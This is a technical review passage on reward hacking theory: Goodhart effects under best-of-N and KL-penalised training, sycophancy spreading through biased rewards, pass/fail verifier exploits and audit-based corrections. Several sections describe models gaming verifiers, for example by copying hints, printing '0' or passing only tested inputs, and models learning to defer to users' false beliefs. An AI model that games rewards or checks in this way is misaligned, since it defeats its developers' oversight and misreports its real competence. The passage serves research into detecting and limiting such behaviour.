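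Gui and colleagues prove the general result for normal errors whose spread σ(r) depends on true quality r. At extreme scores, the average quality approaches the quality level with the largest spread, provided there is only one such level. The log-probability density of a score s at quality r contains the term −(s − r)²/2σ(r)². For large s, this term is dominated by −s²/2σ(r)², which depends on quality only through the spread.

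The paper also simulates selecting the highest-scoring of N answers, with quality spread evenly over a fixed range and six overall correlations between score and quality. When poor answers had the noisier scores, quality peaked at N = 4, 6, 12 and 32 for correlations of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. At a correlation of 0.5, selection with N = 512 did worse than choosing at random. At 0.9 and 0.95, quality had not declined by N = 512, though the theorem implies that it eventually would. When good answers had the noisier scores, quality was still rising at N = 512 in all six cases. Pairwise accuracy was 83% in one of the failing cases, so a good benchmark score doesn't rule out this problem.

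Erratic scores for poor answers seem plausible, since an answer can be bad in many ways that the comparison data never covered. The example also combines features of two Goodhart effects. The score is still quality plus noise, as in the regressional effect, but the highest-scoring answers are the worst, as one would expect from the extremal effect.

### Reversed ranks under a KL penalty

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues study where errors matter when a developer trains the model with a KL penalty instead of using best-of-N. They assume that the proxy reward is a function f of the true reward, and that both rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over the initial model's outputs. Errors in the proxy can therefore change how outputs are ranked but not the distribution of scores.

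Their theorem says that the KL divergence of the optimal trained model depends only on the penalty β, however badly the proxy shuffles the ranks. The average true reward is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)).

Here f⁻¹(u), the true reward of the output at proxy rank u, is the calibration curve. The formula is therefore the best-of-N identity with the weight N·u^(N−1) replaced by one proportional to e^(u/β), so a small β has a similar effect to a large N.

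Zhang and colleagues then compare proxies that reverse the order of the best outputs with those that reverse the order of the worst. They report that when the order of the best outputs is reversed, performance looks acceptable at low KL divergence and collapses at higher KL divergence. A proxy that ranks the top 10% correctly is enough to approach the optimum at moderate KL divergence, even if it ranks everything below that incorrectly. Their formula gives the following averages.

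| β | KL divergence (nats) | Correct ranking | Top 10% reversed | Bottom 90% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The theorem supports the emphasis on high scores only under strong optimization pressure. With β = 0.1, reversing the bottom 90% does far more damage than reversing the top 10%. Reversing the top also does limited damage because it only rearranges good outputs. However small β becomes, the average true reward with the top 10% reversed stays close to 0.90, the true reward of the worst output in that group, so reversing a small top group can't produce the collapse people associate with reward hacking.

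Suppose instead that an exploit causes the proxy to give its highest scores to the worst 1% of outputs and move everything else down slightly. This proxy still satisfies all the theorem's assumptions. With β = 0.01, the average true reward is 0.37, compared with 0.99 if the proxy only reverses the order of the best 1%. Both proxies are wrong about the top 1% of scores, and both give the same KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that accurately ranking high-quality outputs is sufficient for effective training. This is true in their set-up because bad outputs can't hold the top ranks if the best outputs do. Telling excellent outputs from great ones adds little compared with keeping bad outputs out of the top ranks.

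The assumption of uniform proxy rewards also leaves out gaps between scores, which matter for real exploits. The one-in-10,000 exploit from the first section reached 69% of the trained model's answers because it scored a full point above everything else. Under the uniform assumption and the same β of 0.1, the top one in 10,000 outputs would make up only 0.1%. The theorem therefore understates how common a rare exploit can become when its score is far above the rest. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption of uniform true rewards partly because average reward then equals the win rate against the initial model, but a win rate counts a disastrous answer as no worse than any other losing answer.

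The theory assumes that the proxy depends only on true reward, so two equally good answers always get the same score. This excludes random noise and any preference for length or flattery. The assumption is easy to drop, because the formula still works if the calibration curve Q(u) replaces f⁻¹(u). Ties between good and bad answers are harder to include because a proxy with many ties is no longer uniform, so pass/fail rewards need separate treatment.

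### A geometric account

Quality can also decline when no particular part of the reward is faulty. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. The achievable combinations of these frequencies form a many-sided solid, and a reward function is a direction in the same space. If the proxy and true directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving along the proxy direction from inside the solid raises both rewards at first. When training reaches a face of the solid, it can only continue along that face, where increasing the proxy reward may lower the true reward. In small simulated environments such as grid worlds, true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of experiments. Stopping early, based on an upper limit for the angle between the two directions,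 prevented every such fall but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This explains why a fixed mismatch between proxy and goal can be harmless at first and harmful later, but the analysis concerns average reward over whole patterns of behaviour, so it doesn't predict which individual outputs will have the suspicious scores.

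## Theory of a rewarded feature that shifts the whole distribution

A reward can also be slightly wrong about very many outputs. Suppose people choose longer answers, or answers that agree with them, a little more often than quality justifies. A reward model trained on their choices learns to give a small bonus for length or agreement to good and bad answers alike. This is causal Goodhart in the looser sense from the first section.

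In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) calculate how far optimization spreads a rewarded feature. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false.

### The covariance rule

Let g be 1 if an output has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of g is the feature's frequency. Let k = 1/β, so that a larger k means stronger optimization pressure. The optimal trained model weights each output by e^(kr), which makes the new frequency E[g·e^(kr)] / E[e^(kr)], where E is an average over the initial model's answers to one prompt. Subtracting the old frequency, E[g], gives

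change in frequency = Cov(g, e^(kr)) / E[e^(kr)].

For a feature with initial frequency p, this equals

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / E[e^(kr)],

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(kr) among outputs with and without the feature. Equivalently, training multiplies the feature's odds, p/(1 − p), by m₁/m₀.

Shapira and colleagues infer from the factor p(1 − p) that a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs is effectively safe from amplification, but this holds only if m₁/m₀ is modest. For the one-in-10,000 exploit from the first section, p(1 − p) was about 0.0001, but the odds grew by a factor of 22,000.

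Under weak pressure, e^(kr) is close to 1 + kr, so the change in the feature's frequency is approximately k × Cov(g, r), which equals k × p(1 − p) × the gap between the two groups' mean rewards. The feature therefore becomes more common if outputs with it score higher on average. For best-of-N, the exact change is N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is an output's rank by reward, scaled from 0 to 1.

### A bonus of half a standard deviation

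Suppose 30% of the initial model's outputs have a feature, rewards are normal with standard deviation 1 in both groups, and the feature adds 0.5 to the mean. Then m₁/m₀ = e^(0.5k), and the feature's frequency varies as follows.

| Outputs | Share with the feature |
|---|---|
| All initial outputs | 30% |
| Lowest-scoring 1% | 10% |
| Top half | 38% |
| Top 10% | 50% |
| Top 1% | 62% |
| Best-of-16 | 50% |
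| Best-of-100 | 60% |
| Trained model, k = 2 | 54% |
| Trained model, k = 4 | 76% |

No single output looks anomalous. The average output with the feature scores above 69% of those without it, and over a third of the top 1% lack it. An expert who read the top 1% would notice the pattern only by comparing how often the feature appears there and in a random sample. Fifty outputs from each would usually be enough, provided the expert knew which feature to count. The expert still couldn't conclude that the reward was wrong, because a sound reward would produce the same counts if the feature really made answers half a standard deviation better.

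If the bonus is entirely unearned and the feature is unrelated to quality, the loss of quality is small. The top 1% of outputs average 2.58 standard deviations above the mean in quality, compared with 2.67 under a sound reward. Expected quality at a score s is s minus half the share of outputs at that score that have the feature. This share rises too slowly for the calibration curve to dip, so best-of-N never gets worse as N grows. For a bonus of b standard deviations, the curve dips only if b is greater than 2. Under a KL penalty, the trained model has exactly the same average quality as with a sound reward and the same k, by the argument about independent errors in the second section.

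When a rewarded feature shifts the whole distribution, the harm is the feature itself. Extra length may only be a nuisance, but agreeing with a user who is wrong is an error, and a rise in such agreement from 30% to 76% is serious.

As k increases, nearly every output has the feature (98% at k = 10). Almost all scores then include the same unearned half point, which only a comparison with the initial model's outputs would reveal. The shift is even clearer for a graded feature such as length. If length and reward are jointly normal, training adds k × Cov(length, reward) to the average length and leaves the spread unchanged. If length has a standard deviation of 100 words and a correlation of 0.2 with reward, k = 2 adds 40 words to the average.

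### Features that spread without a bonus

The covariance rule applies even when the reward doesn't respond to the feature. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a version for a single training step, in which the change in a feature's frequency equals the covariance between the feature and the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. Biologists know this as the Price equation. *The Price equation program* (2018) gives the corresponding formula for natural selection, in which the change in a trait equals the covariance between the trait and fitness.

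Soubki and colleagues first trained a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on quality, but a separate trait spread when it was positively correlated with quality and became rarer when the correlation was negative. They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test.

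The estimated covariances closely matched the measured changes, as they must if the sampling is adequate, because the equation is an identity. The equation also uses the updated model's probabilities, so it can explain a change after the training step but can't forecast it. More importantly, rewarding only correct answers taught the model to defer to the user, because deferring usually went with being correct.

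### When the average and the tail disagree

The gap in mean rewards predicts the direction of change only under weak pressure. As k grows, m₁ and m₀ depend increasingly on the highest scores in each group. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which the group with the feature has the higher mean reward, but a few very high scores in the other group eventually outweigh that advantage.

The reverse case matters more for reward hacking. Suppose outputs without the feature always score 1, while those with it usually score 0 but score 5 one time in 100. The feature lowers the reward by 0.95 on average, so weak training makes it rarer. If 30% of outputs have the feature at first, that share falls to 22% at k = 0.64 and rises back to 28% at k = 1. At k = 2, it reaches 93%, and over 99% of outputs with the feature score 5.

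This happens because the effect of a small increase in k depends on the mean gap among the *current* model's outputs. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, which raises the average reward for the feature until the gap changes sign. A developer who measured the gap only on the initial model would have expected the feature to disappear. In this case, reading the highest-scoring initial outputs would have warned them, since the exploits made up 0.3% of outputs and had the highest score.

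A difference in spread can have the same effect without any separate group of exploits. If rewards are normal in both groups and the feature lowers the mean by d, the logarithm of m₁/m₀ is

−dk + k²(σ₁² − σ₀²)/2,

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations with and without the feature. The penalty grows in proportion to k, but the effect of the wider spread grows with k². A feature that costs half a point but has a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1 spreads once k exceeds 0.8.

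### From biased labels to a biased reward

In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log-odds that people prefer the first to the second. If labellers choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 62% of the time, the odds are about 1.65 to 1, and the learned reward gives agreement a bonus of about 0.5, as in the worked example. Training can then turn this mild preference among labellers into a strong tendency in the model, because it multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.65^k, which is 2.7 at k = 2 and 7.4 at k = 4.

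Shapira and colleagues prove that when the odds vary between pairs of answers, the mean reward gap equals the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one, taken over all such pairs. This average can be negative even if labellers usually prefer agreement. For example, suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their mean reward is 0.09 lower than that of corrections.

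The very bad answers pull down the mean but contribute almost nothing to m₁, so agreement spreads at any k above about 0.1. For all but the weakest training, the labellers' overall win rate correctly predicts whether agreement spreads here, while the mean gap points in the wrong direction.

The proof also assumes that people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. Real preferences may not fit it, for instance if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The paper constructs a case with four answers in which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 but the fitted reward disfavours it by 0.07. Another theorem guarantees the right sign when the labellers' bias is large compared with the reward model's error on these pairs.

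Shapira and colleagues suggest that labellers might favour agreement because they prefer a supportive answer, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason is important, they conjecture that sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but they don't test this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a similar process, in which a systematic shift in the raters' state changes the learned reward, which then changes the relative odds of the trained model's responses.

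### The smallest penalty that stops the spread

A developer with a reliable way to detect agreement can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues look for the model closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained model, on the condition that it agrees no more often than the initial model. They prove that the solution is unique and that the penalty is

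(1/k) × log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if this is negative. It exactly cancels the factor by which training would have multiplied the odds. In the worked example, the penalty is 0.5 for every k, the same as the bonus.

Every agreeing answer receives the same penalty, so the penalty changes how often the model agrees but not the relative probabilities of the agreeing answers. This preserves whatever else the reward taught the model, including any exploit among those answers. In the example with rare scores of 5, a penalty of 1.7 at k = 2 would hold the feature at 30%, but nearly all of that 30% would still be the high-scoring exploit, which made up only 0.3% of outputs before training.

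The formula also sets a separate penalty for each prompt, which would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore offer a version with a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement from rising. They haven't tested either version in training, and they warn that a model optimized against an imperfect agreement detector may learn to exploit the detector.

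A penalty on one feature can also encourage another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, while its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The penalty was a fixed amount per token rather than the minimal correction, so the experiment doesn't directly test the theorem, but it shows that the targeted feature can return to normal while the answers get worse.

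### Causal or regressional?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats causal Goodhart as a generalisation of the regressional effect. Its example is a reward model that learns to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Selecting for reward then produces extra length that adds no quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected this effect to look much like random noise in their experiments, which tracked proxy and true reward as optimisation increased.

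In the worked example, a modest bonus makes scores overstate quality, but the highest-scoring outputs are still the best, as with independent normal errors. The effect isn't causal under Manheim and Garrabrant's strict definition, which requires an intervention. In this idealised theory, even reinforcement learning is a form of selection, because the optimal trained model, like best-of-N, only reweights answers that the initial model could already give.

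More preference data reduces the random error that comes from a limited sample, but the bonus for agreement remains even with the unlimited data that Shapira and colleagues assume, because the labellers themselves prefer agreement. A bonus also leaves a recognisable feature in the outputs, which a developer can count before and after training.

A bonus that starts out steady may not remain so either. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also use length to illustrate extremal Goodhart. Longer answers may be better throughout the range the reward model saw in training, and the reward model may then keep rewarding length beyond the point where more text helps. A shift that begins among ordinary scores can thus carry the model being trained into the high-scoring region where the reward fails.

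## Theory of pass/fail rewards: exploits that tie with correct answers

Under a pass/fail verifier, successful exploits and correct answers both score 1, so there is no upper tail to inspect. Developers call training on such verifiers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and use it mainly for mathematics and code.

### Correct answers and accepted errors

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) divides a model's outputs into correct answers, accepted errors (which pass without doing the task) and rejected outputs. It assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so the average reward is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of an accepted error. The hacked share is the fraction of accepted outputs that are errors.

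| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 45% |
| Accepted errors | 10% | 30% |
| Average reward | 60% | 75% |
| Hacked share | 17% | 40% |

The reward rises by 15 points although the model solves fewer problems. Correctness is the acceptance rate multiplied by (1 − hacked share), so the increases in acceptance and in the hacked share have opposite effects on it. If the hacked share had stayed at 17%, the higher acceptance rate would have raised correctness to 62.5%. The larger hacked share lowers that by 17.5 points. If the hacked share had only doubled, to 33%, correctness would have stayed at 50%, so a growing hacked share doesn't always mean that the model solves fewer problems.

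Selection alone can't produce these numbers. With a pass/fail reward, best-of-N returns a random passing answer if there is one. If the acceptance rate is p and the hacked share is q, the result is correct with probability

(1 − (1 − p)^N) × (1 − q),

which rises from 50% at N = 1 to 81% at N = 4 and then levels off at 83%. The optimal trained model under a KL penalty also leaves the hacked share on each prompt at its initial value, because it multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor.

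The hacked share of passing outputs can still rise across prompts. Suppose the model answers the easy half of its prompts correctly 90% of the time, and on the hard half it never answers correctly but finds an exploit 10% of the time. The hacked share is 10% at first and 50% once every output passes, because the hard prompts had the most reward left to gain. Correctness also rises, from 45% to 50%. It can fall only if training departs from this uniform reweighting, as gradient updates to a real model do.

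### When the hacked share grows

Moya and colleagues model training as gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. For each group of outputs, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability. This is the direction in parameter space that makes the group more common most quickly. With G for correct answers, H for accepted errors and N for rejected outputs, the log-odds that an accepted output is an error change at the rate

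p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²].

The hacked share grows whenever the bracket is positive.

The first term, *leakage*, is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also moves the model from correct answers toward exploits, and negative if it moves the model away from exploits. The last term, *hack bias*, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted outputs, so training pushes harder toward them the more common they are.

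In the simplest case, the model has three possible outputs, one of each type, and a separate parameter for each. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if exploits already outnumber correct answers. If the model starts with 50% correct answers and 10% exploits, hack bias is 0.33, so the hacked share would fall. The increase from 17% to 40% therefore requires more favourable leakage, which can arise when different outputs share parameters.

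Moya and colleagues tested the condition in a contextual bandit, a one-step decision problem, small enough to compute every probability exactly. Each answer had four numerical features, two of which mattered. The first of these averaged 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. The second averaged −1 for correct answers and +1 for exploits. The acceptance rate started at 67% and the hacked share at 30%, which made the initial hack bias 1.2. Moya and colleagues then varied only the second feature of the rejected answers.

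| Average second feature of rejected answers | Initial leakage | Correctness as reward rose |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | +1 | rose briefly, then fell |
| −0.5 | −1 | rose, then fell later |
| 0.5 | −3 | rose throughout |

With the rejected answers at −1.5, moving toward correct answers means raising the second feature, and continuing to raise it favours exploits. So the mistakes a verifier catches can affect whether the ones it misses spread. The initial hacked share also mattered. With the rejected answers at −0.5, correctness rose throughout when the hacked share started at 10% and fell throughout when it started at 50%.

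The condition describes a single moment in training. A larger hacked share strengthens hack bias, which can increase the share further, but the gradients also change and may stop this growth. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of training on naturally incomplete test suites, found that the share of accepted errors stayed flat or fell slightly.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a more optimistic theory for verifiers that make random mistakes. It shows that wrong answers die out if the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. This doesn't protect against an exploit that passes every time, because the verifier accepts it as often as a correct answer.

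### When every answer passes

The factor p(1 − p) in the growth rate shrinks to zero as the acceptance rate approaches 100%. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method for RLVR, has a similar property. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The result, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

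*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the advantage of a passing answer as √((K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk)), where K is the number of answers in the group and k is the number that pass. For groups of 16, the formula gives the following values.

| Passing answers in the group | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of each passing answer | 3.75 | 1.68 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0 |

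An exploit is therefore reinforced most strongly when it is the only answer to pass, which is most likely on a hard prompt. When all 16 answers pass, none is reinforced or discouraged, so that group does not shift the model from exploits toward correct answers.

If each answer to a prompt passes independently with probability p, all eight answers in a group pass with probability p⁸. This is 10% at p = 0.75, 66% at 0.95 and 92% at 0.99, so most of the training signal on a prompt disappears well before p reaches 1.

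*Too Correct to Learn* (2026) treats this saturation as a problem with data on which the model already succeeds. But with a flawed verifier, a prompt can saturate before the model has learned to solve it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic with a verifier that accepted answers close to the right one. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave. Almost all answers earned the reward, and training stalled at a lower accuracy than it reached with an exact verifier.

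Saturation doesn't completely freeze the hacked share, because updates on other prompts change the shared parameters and any KL penalty pulls the model toward its starting point. The result also depends on comparing each answer with its group. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes giving every pass an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the rest of the group. Under that rule, when every answer in a group passes, training would reinforce them all, including the exploits.

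### What the training record cannot establish

A developer might look for a growing hacked share in the training run itself. Moya and colleagues study what can be learned about correctness from the training record, which they define broadly as every prompt, output and verdict, plus all the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients. They hold the verifier, the prompts, the initial model and the training procedure fixed.

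Take the made-up example again and swap the labels on the accepted outputs, so that the supposed exploits are correct and the supposedly correct answers are errors. Correctness now rises from 10% to 30%, and the hacked share falls from 83% to 60%. Yet the verifier would have given the same rewards, so with the same random choices, the model would have produced the same outputs and received the same updates at every step. One record fits both a run that went wrong and a run that went well. Three limits follow:

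- **Detection.** The record also fits a world in which every accepted output is correct. An alarm based only on the record goes off equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.
- **Identification.** Even if the developer knows that exploits exist, any method of judging a particular accepted output from the record has at least a 50% chance of error under one of the two labellings.
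- **Selective control.** The developer wants to make exploits rarer without making correct answers rarer. An update that does this under one labelling makes correct answers rarer under the other, so no rule based only on the record can guarantee it.

The limit on selective control applies to a KL penalty because the penalty restricts how far the model moves, but not whether it moves toward exploits. In the made-up example, the shift could happen with a KL divergence of only 0.16 nats.

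The assumption that the verifier never rejects correct answers is unrealistic. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that rigid matching rules in maths training often mark valid answers wrong. The three limits still hold without this assumption, because allowing false rejections only adds possible labellings. The assumption that the verifier stays fixed matters more, because tests added during training may provide information about correctness that the old record lacked.

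These limits apply to guarantees that must hold for every possible labelling, including absurd ones in which overwriting the test file counts as solving the problem. The record contains the full text of every output but no information about how that text relates to correctness. A reader who understands the task supplies this information and may rule out an absurd labelling after reading one program. Subtler errors, such as a program that fails only on untested inputs, take more work to find, but the theorems don't rule out finding them.

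The results are almost obvious, since a quantity that never affects the record can't be recovered from it. They are still useful because a steadily rising pass rate is easy to mistake for evidence that the model is improving.

### Correcting training with audits

An audit provides the missing information about whether an accepted output is correct. Moya and colleagues' method, projected audit correction, uses audits to estimate the direction in parameter space that would make the audited exploits more common. It removes the part of that direction that would change the acceptance rate, then moves the parameters the opposite way. Accepted outputs are either correct or exploits, so when a small step leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, any probability taken from exploits goes to correct answers.

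The theorem assumes that the audits cover every exploit the model produces and that the correction outweighs ordinary training's push toward exploits. Partial coverage can also work if suppressing the audited exploits tends to suppress the others.

At the start of training in the bandit, a third of the outputs were correct, a third were exploits and a third were rejected. Ordinary training and training with a penalty on the size of the reward gradient both made exploits more common. The projected correction made exploits rarer and correct answers more common throughout. Without the projection, the correction initially made both exploits and correct answers rarer. In a version with a small neural network, auditing only a small fraction of the exploits left many of them in place.

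The language-model test used the small model Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule table, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint with the correct last pair but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint passed. Training started with examples of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, followed by 20 rounds of GRPO. The table gives average results on test prompts over five runs.

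| Model | Correct | Exploits | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 30.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| GRPO alone | 2.2% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 97.2% | 1.7% | 98.9% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% | 99.5% |
| Correction without projection, all audited | 98.4% | 1.2% | 99.7% |

The four trained models have almost the same average reward, though one is nearly always wrong and the others are nearly always right. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers reduced audits from about 293 to 72 per run. The projection made correctness rise sooner but didn't make it higher at the end, so most of the benefit came from the audits.

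Before GRPO, the model had already learned to copy hints and did so more often than it answered correctly. Exploits therefore had an advantage from the start, so the test can't show whether a rare exploit would have spread. The audits also made no errors, while human checks or a stronger test suite might.

Li and colleagues change the reward of a caught exploit instead of correcting the gradient. They set it as far below the reward for a failure as the reward for a pass is above it, which would be −1 with rewards of 0 and 1. If every passing answer in a group is an exploit and the audit catches them all, this exactly reverses every advantage. Giving caught exploits the same reward as failures would make every advantage in that group zero, because all the answers would have the same reward. Training would then stop reinforcing the exploits in that group but would not discourage them.

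An experiment compared the two choices, the failure reward and a lower one, on programming problems with Qwen3-4B, starting when about 24% of its outputs were exploits. The audits covered the eight groups with the fewest passing answers at each step. In the last ten of 40 steps, exploits made up 46% of outputs with the failure reward and 0.04% with the lower reward. Each setting was run only once, and the choice of which groups to audit also affected the results.

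### Caps and partial credit

Capping a graded reward can make an exploit in the upper tail tie with correct answers. The one-in-10,000 exploit in the first section leads by one point. If a cap removed that lead, training would no longer make the exploit more common, but sorting by score would no longer reveal it.

Partial credit can move an exploit to the middle of the score range. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward for generated code that starts at 0.2 for valid syntax, rising to 0.4 if the program runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the fraction of tests the program passes. A program that only prints an irrelevant word therefore scores 0.6, which is more than a genuine attempt that crashes and less than a program that passes a single test.

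Suppose the initial model responds to a hard prompt with a full solution 1% of the time, a program that just prints a word 9% of the time, and a program that crashes and scores 0.2 the other 90% of the time. The optimal trained model under a KL penalty then changes with β as follows.

| Output | Initial model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution (score 1) | 1% | 4% | 26% | 84% |
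| Prints a word (score 0.6) | 9% | 17% | 32% | 14% |
| Crashes (score 0.2) | 90% | 78% | 43% | 3% |

The exploit becomes more common under moderate optimization pressure and less common under strong pressure, when full solutions replace it. If the initial model never produced a full solution, the exploit would instead reach 84% at β = 0.1.

GRPO can favour the exploit even when full solutions exist, because it compares only the answers it samples. At a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no full solution. If seven programs in such a group crash and one exploits the reward by printing a word, only the exploit has a positive advantage. *Agnostics* (2025) reports a similar result. When code that ran but gave the wrong output earned a partial reward of 0.2, models often wrote programs that ignored the problem, for instance by printing only "0". Once every program in a group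 does this, all the scores are equal and the group provides no training signal, even though none of the scores is near the maximum.

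## Experiments against a simulated true reward

To find out when a real reward stops tracking true quality, an experimenter needs a proxy score and a true-quality score for thousands of outputs, and people can't label that many. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores define true quality in their experiments. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model and used them as proxies, so they could score any output both ways.

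### A 6-billion-parameter stand-in for people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton used GPT-3 language models that answered a broad range of instructions. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher score always counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which were held out for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter model against each proxy, using best-of-N and reinforcement learning, and tracked the average gold score.

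The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, two formulas fit the gold score well:

- best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The initial model's average gold score is set to zero. Each method has its own coefficients α and β, where α sets how fast the gold score rises before overoptimization matters and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces the gain.

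For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose their formula for best-of-N results after seeing data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Suppose the peak comes at 4 nats, or N of about 150. Best-of-60,000 would then keep two-thirds of the peak gain, and the gold score would return to the initial average only at N of about 24 million. The average gold score can therefore decline over a wide range of N while the selected outputs remain much better than typical ones.

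Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the gold score, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Under reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy size, so the gain from larger proxies came from a smaller β. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although this may depend on the training settings.

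### Linking the curves to the four Goodhart effects

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* links the linear term, α, to the regressional effect. The theory of independent normal errors explains why. When scores are normal, the optimal trained model's average proxy score rises by √2 × d standard deviations, which is linear in d. Expected quality is a fixed fraction of the proxy score, so the gold score is also linear in d, with a smaller slope. The difference between the slopes is the part of the proxy gain that comes from noise.

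A straight line never turns down. The measured gold score did, so purely normal, independent errors can't be the whole explanation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of the fall, and so most of the β term, to the extremal effect, because optimization moves outputs away from the proxy's training data. They interpret the smaller β of larger proxies as a sign that larger proxies are more robust to this shift.

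This explanation is plausible, but the curves don't establish it. A few very large errors, or noisier scores for poor answers, would also make the average fall. A gold score below zero would rule out independent errors of any kind, since selection is never worse on average than picking at random when errors are independent. In the made-up example, reaching a gold score below zero would require more than 24 million samples per prompt.

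In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao et al. expected causal Goodhart effects to look like regressional ones. They expected no adversarial effects because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that the scaling laws might break down for models that could. The curves therefore can't be used to predict where a deliberate exploit would score.

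### Ensembles and the errors their members share

If optimization exploits errors specific to one reward model, averaging several should help. Wang and colleagues report that Coste and colleagues found substantially less overoptimization with ensembles, under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both did better than a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles did best. Some reward hacking remained even with separate pretraining, because every member made similar errors.

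Averaging an ensemble's scores does not reduce the error its members share. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and each member's error has a variance of 1, half of it shared by all members. With normal errors, expected quality is 0.5 times the score for a single member, 0.625 times the average score for five members, and at most 0.67 times the average score for an ensemble of any size.

Ensembles also change where exploits appear. An exploit that gains five points from one of five members adds only one point to the average, and can add nothing if the ensemble uses its lowest member's score, while an exploit that gains five points from every member keeps its full advantage. The top of the ranking should therefore contain mostly shared errors, which disagreement between members doesn't reveal. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites Gleave and Irving, who found that an ensemble's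 estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors.

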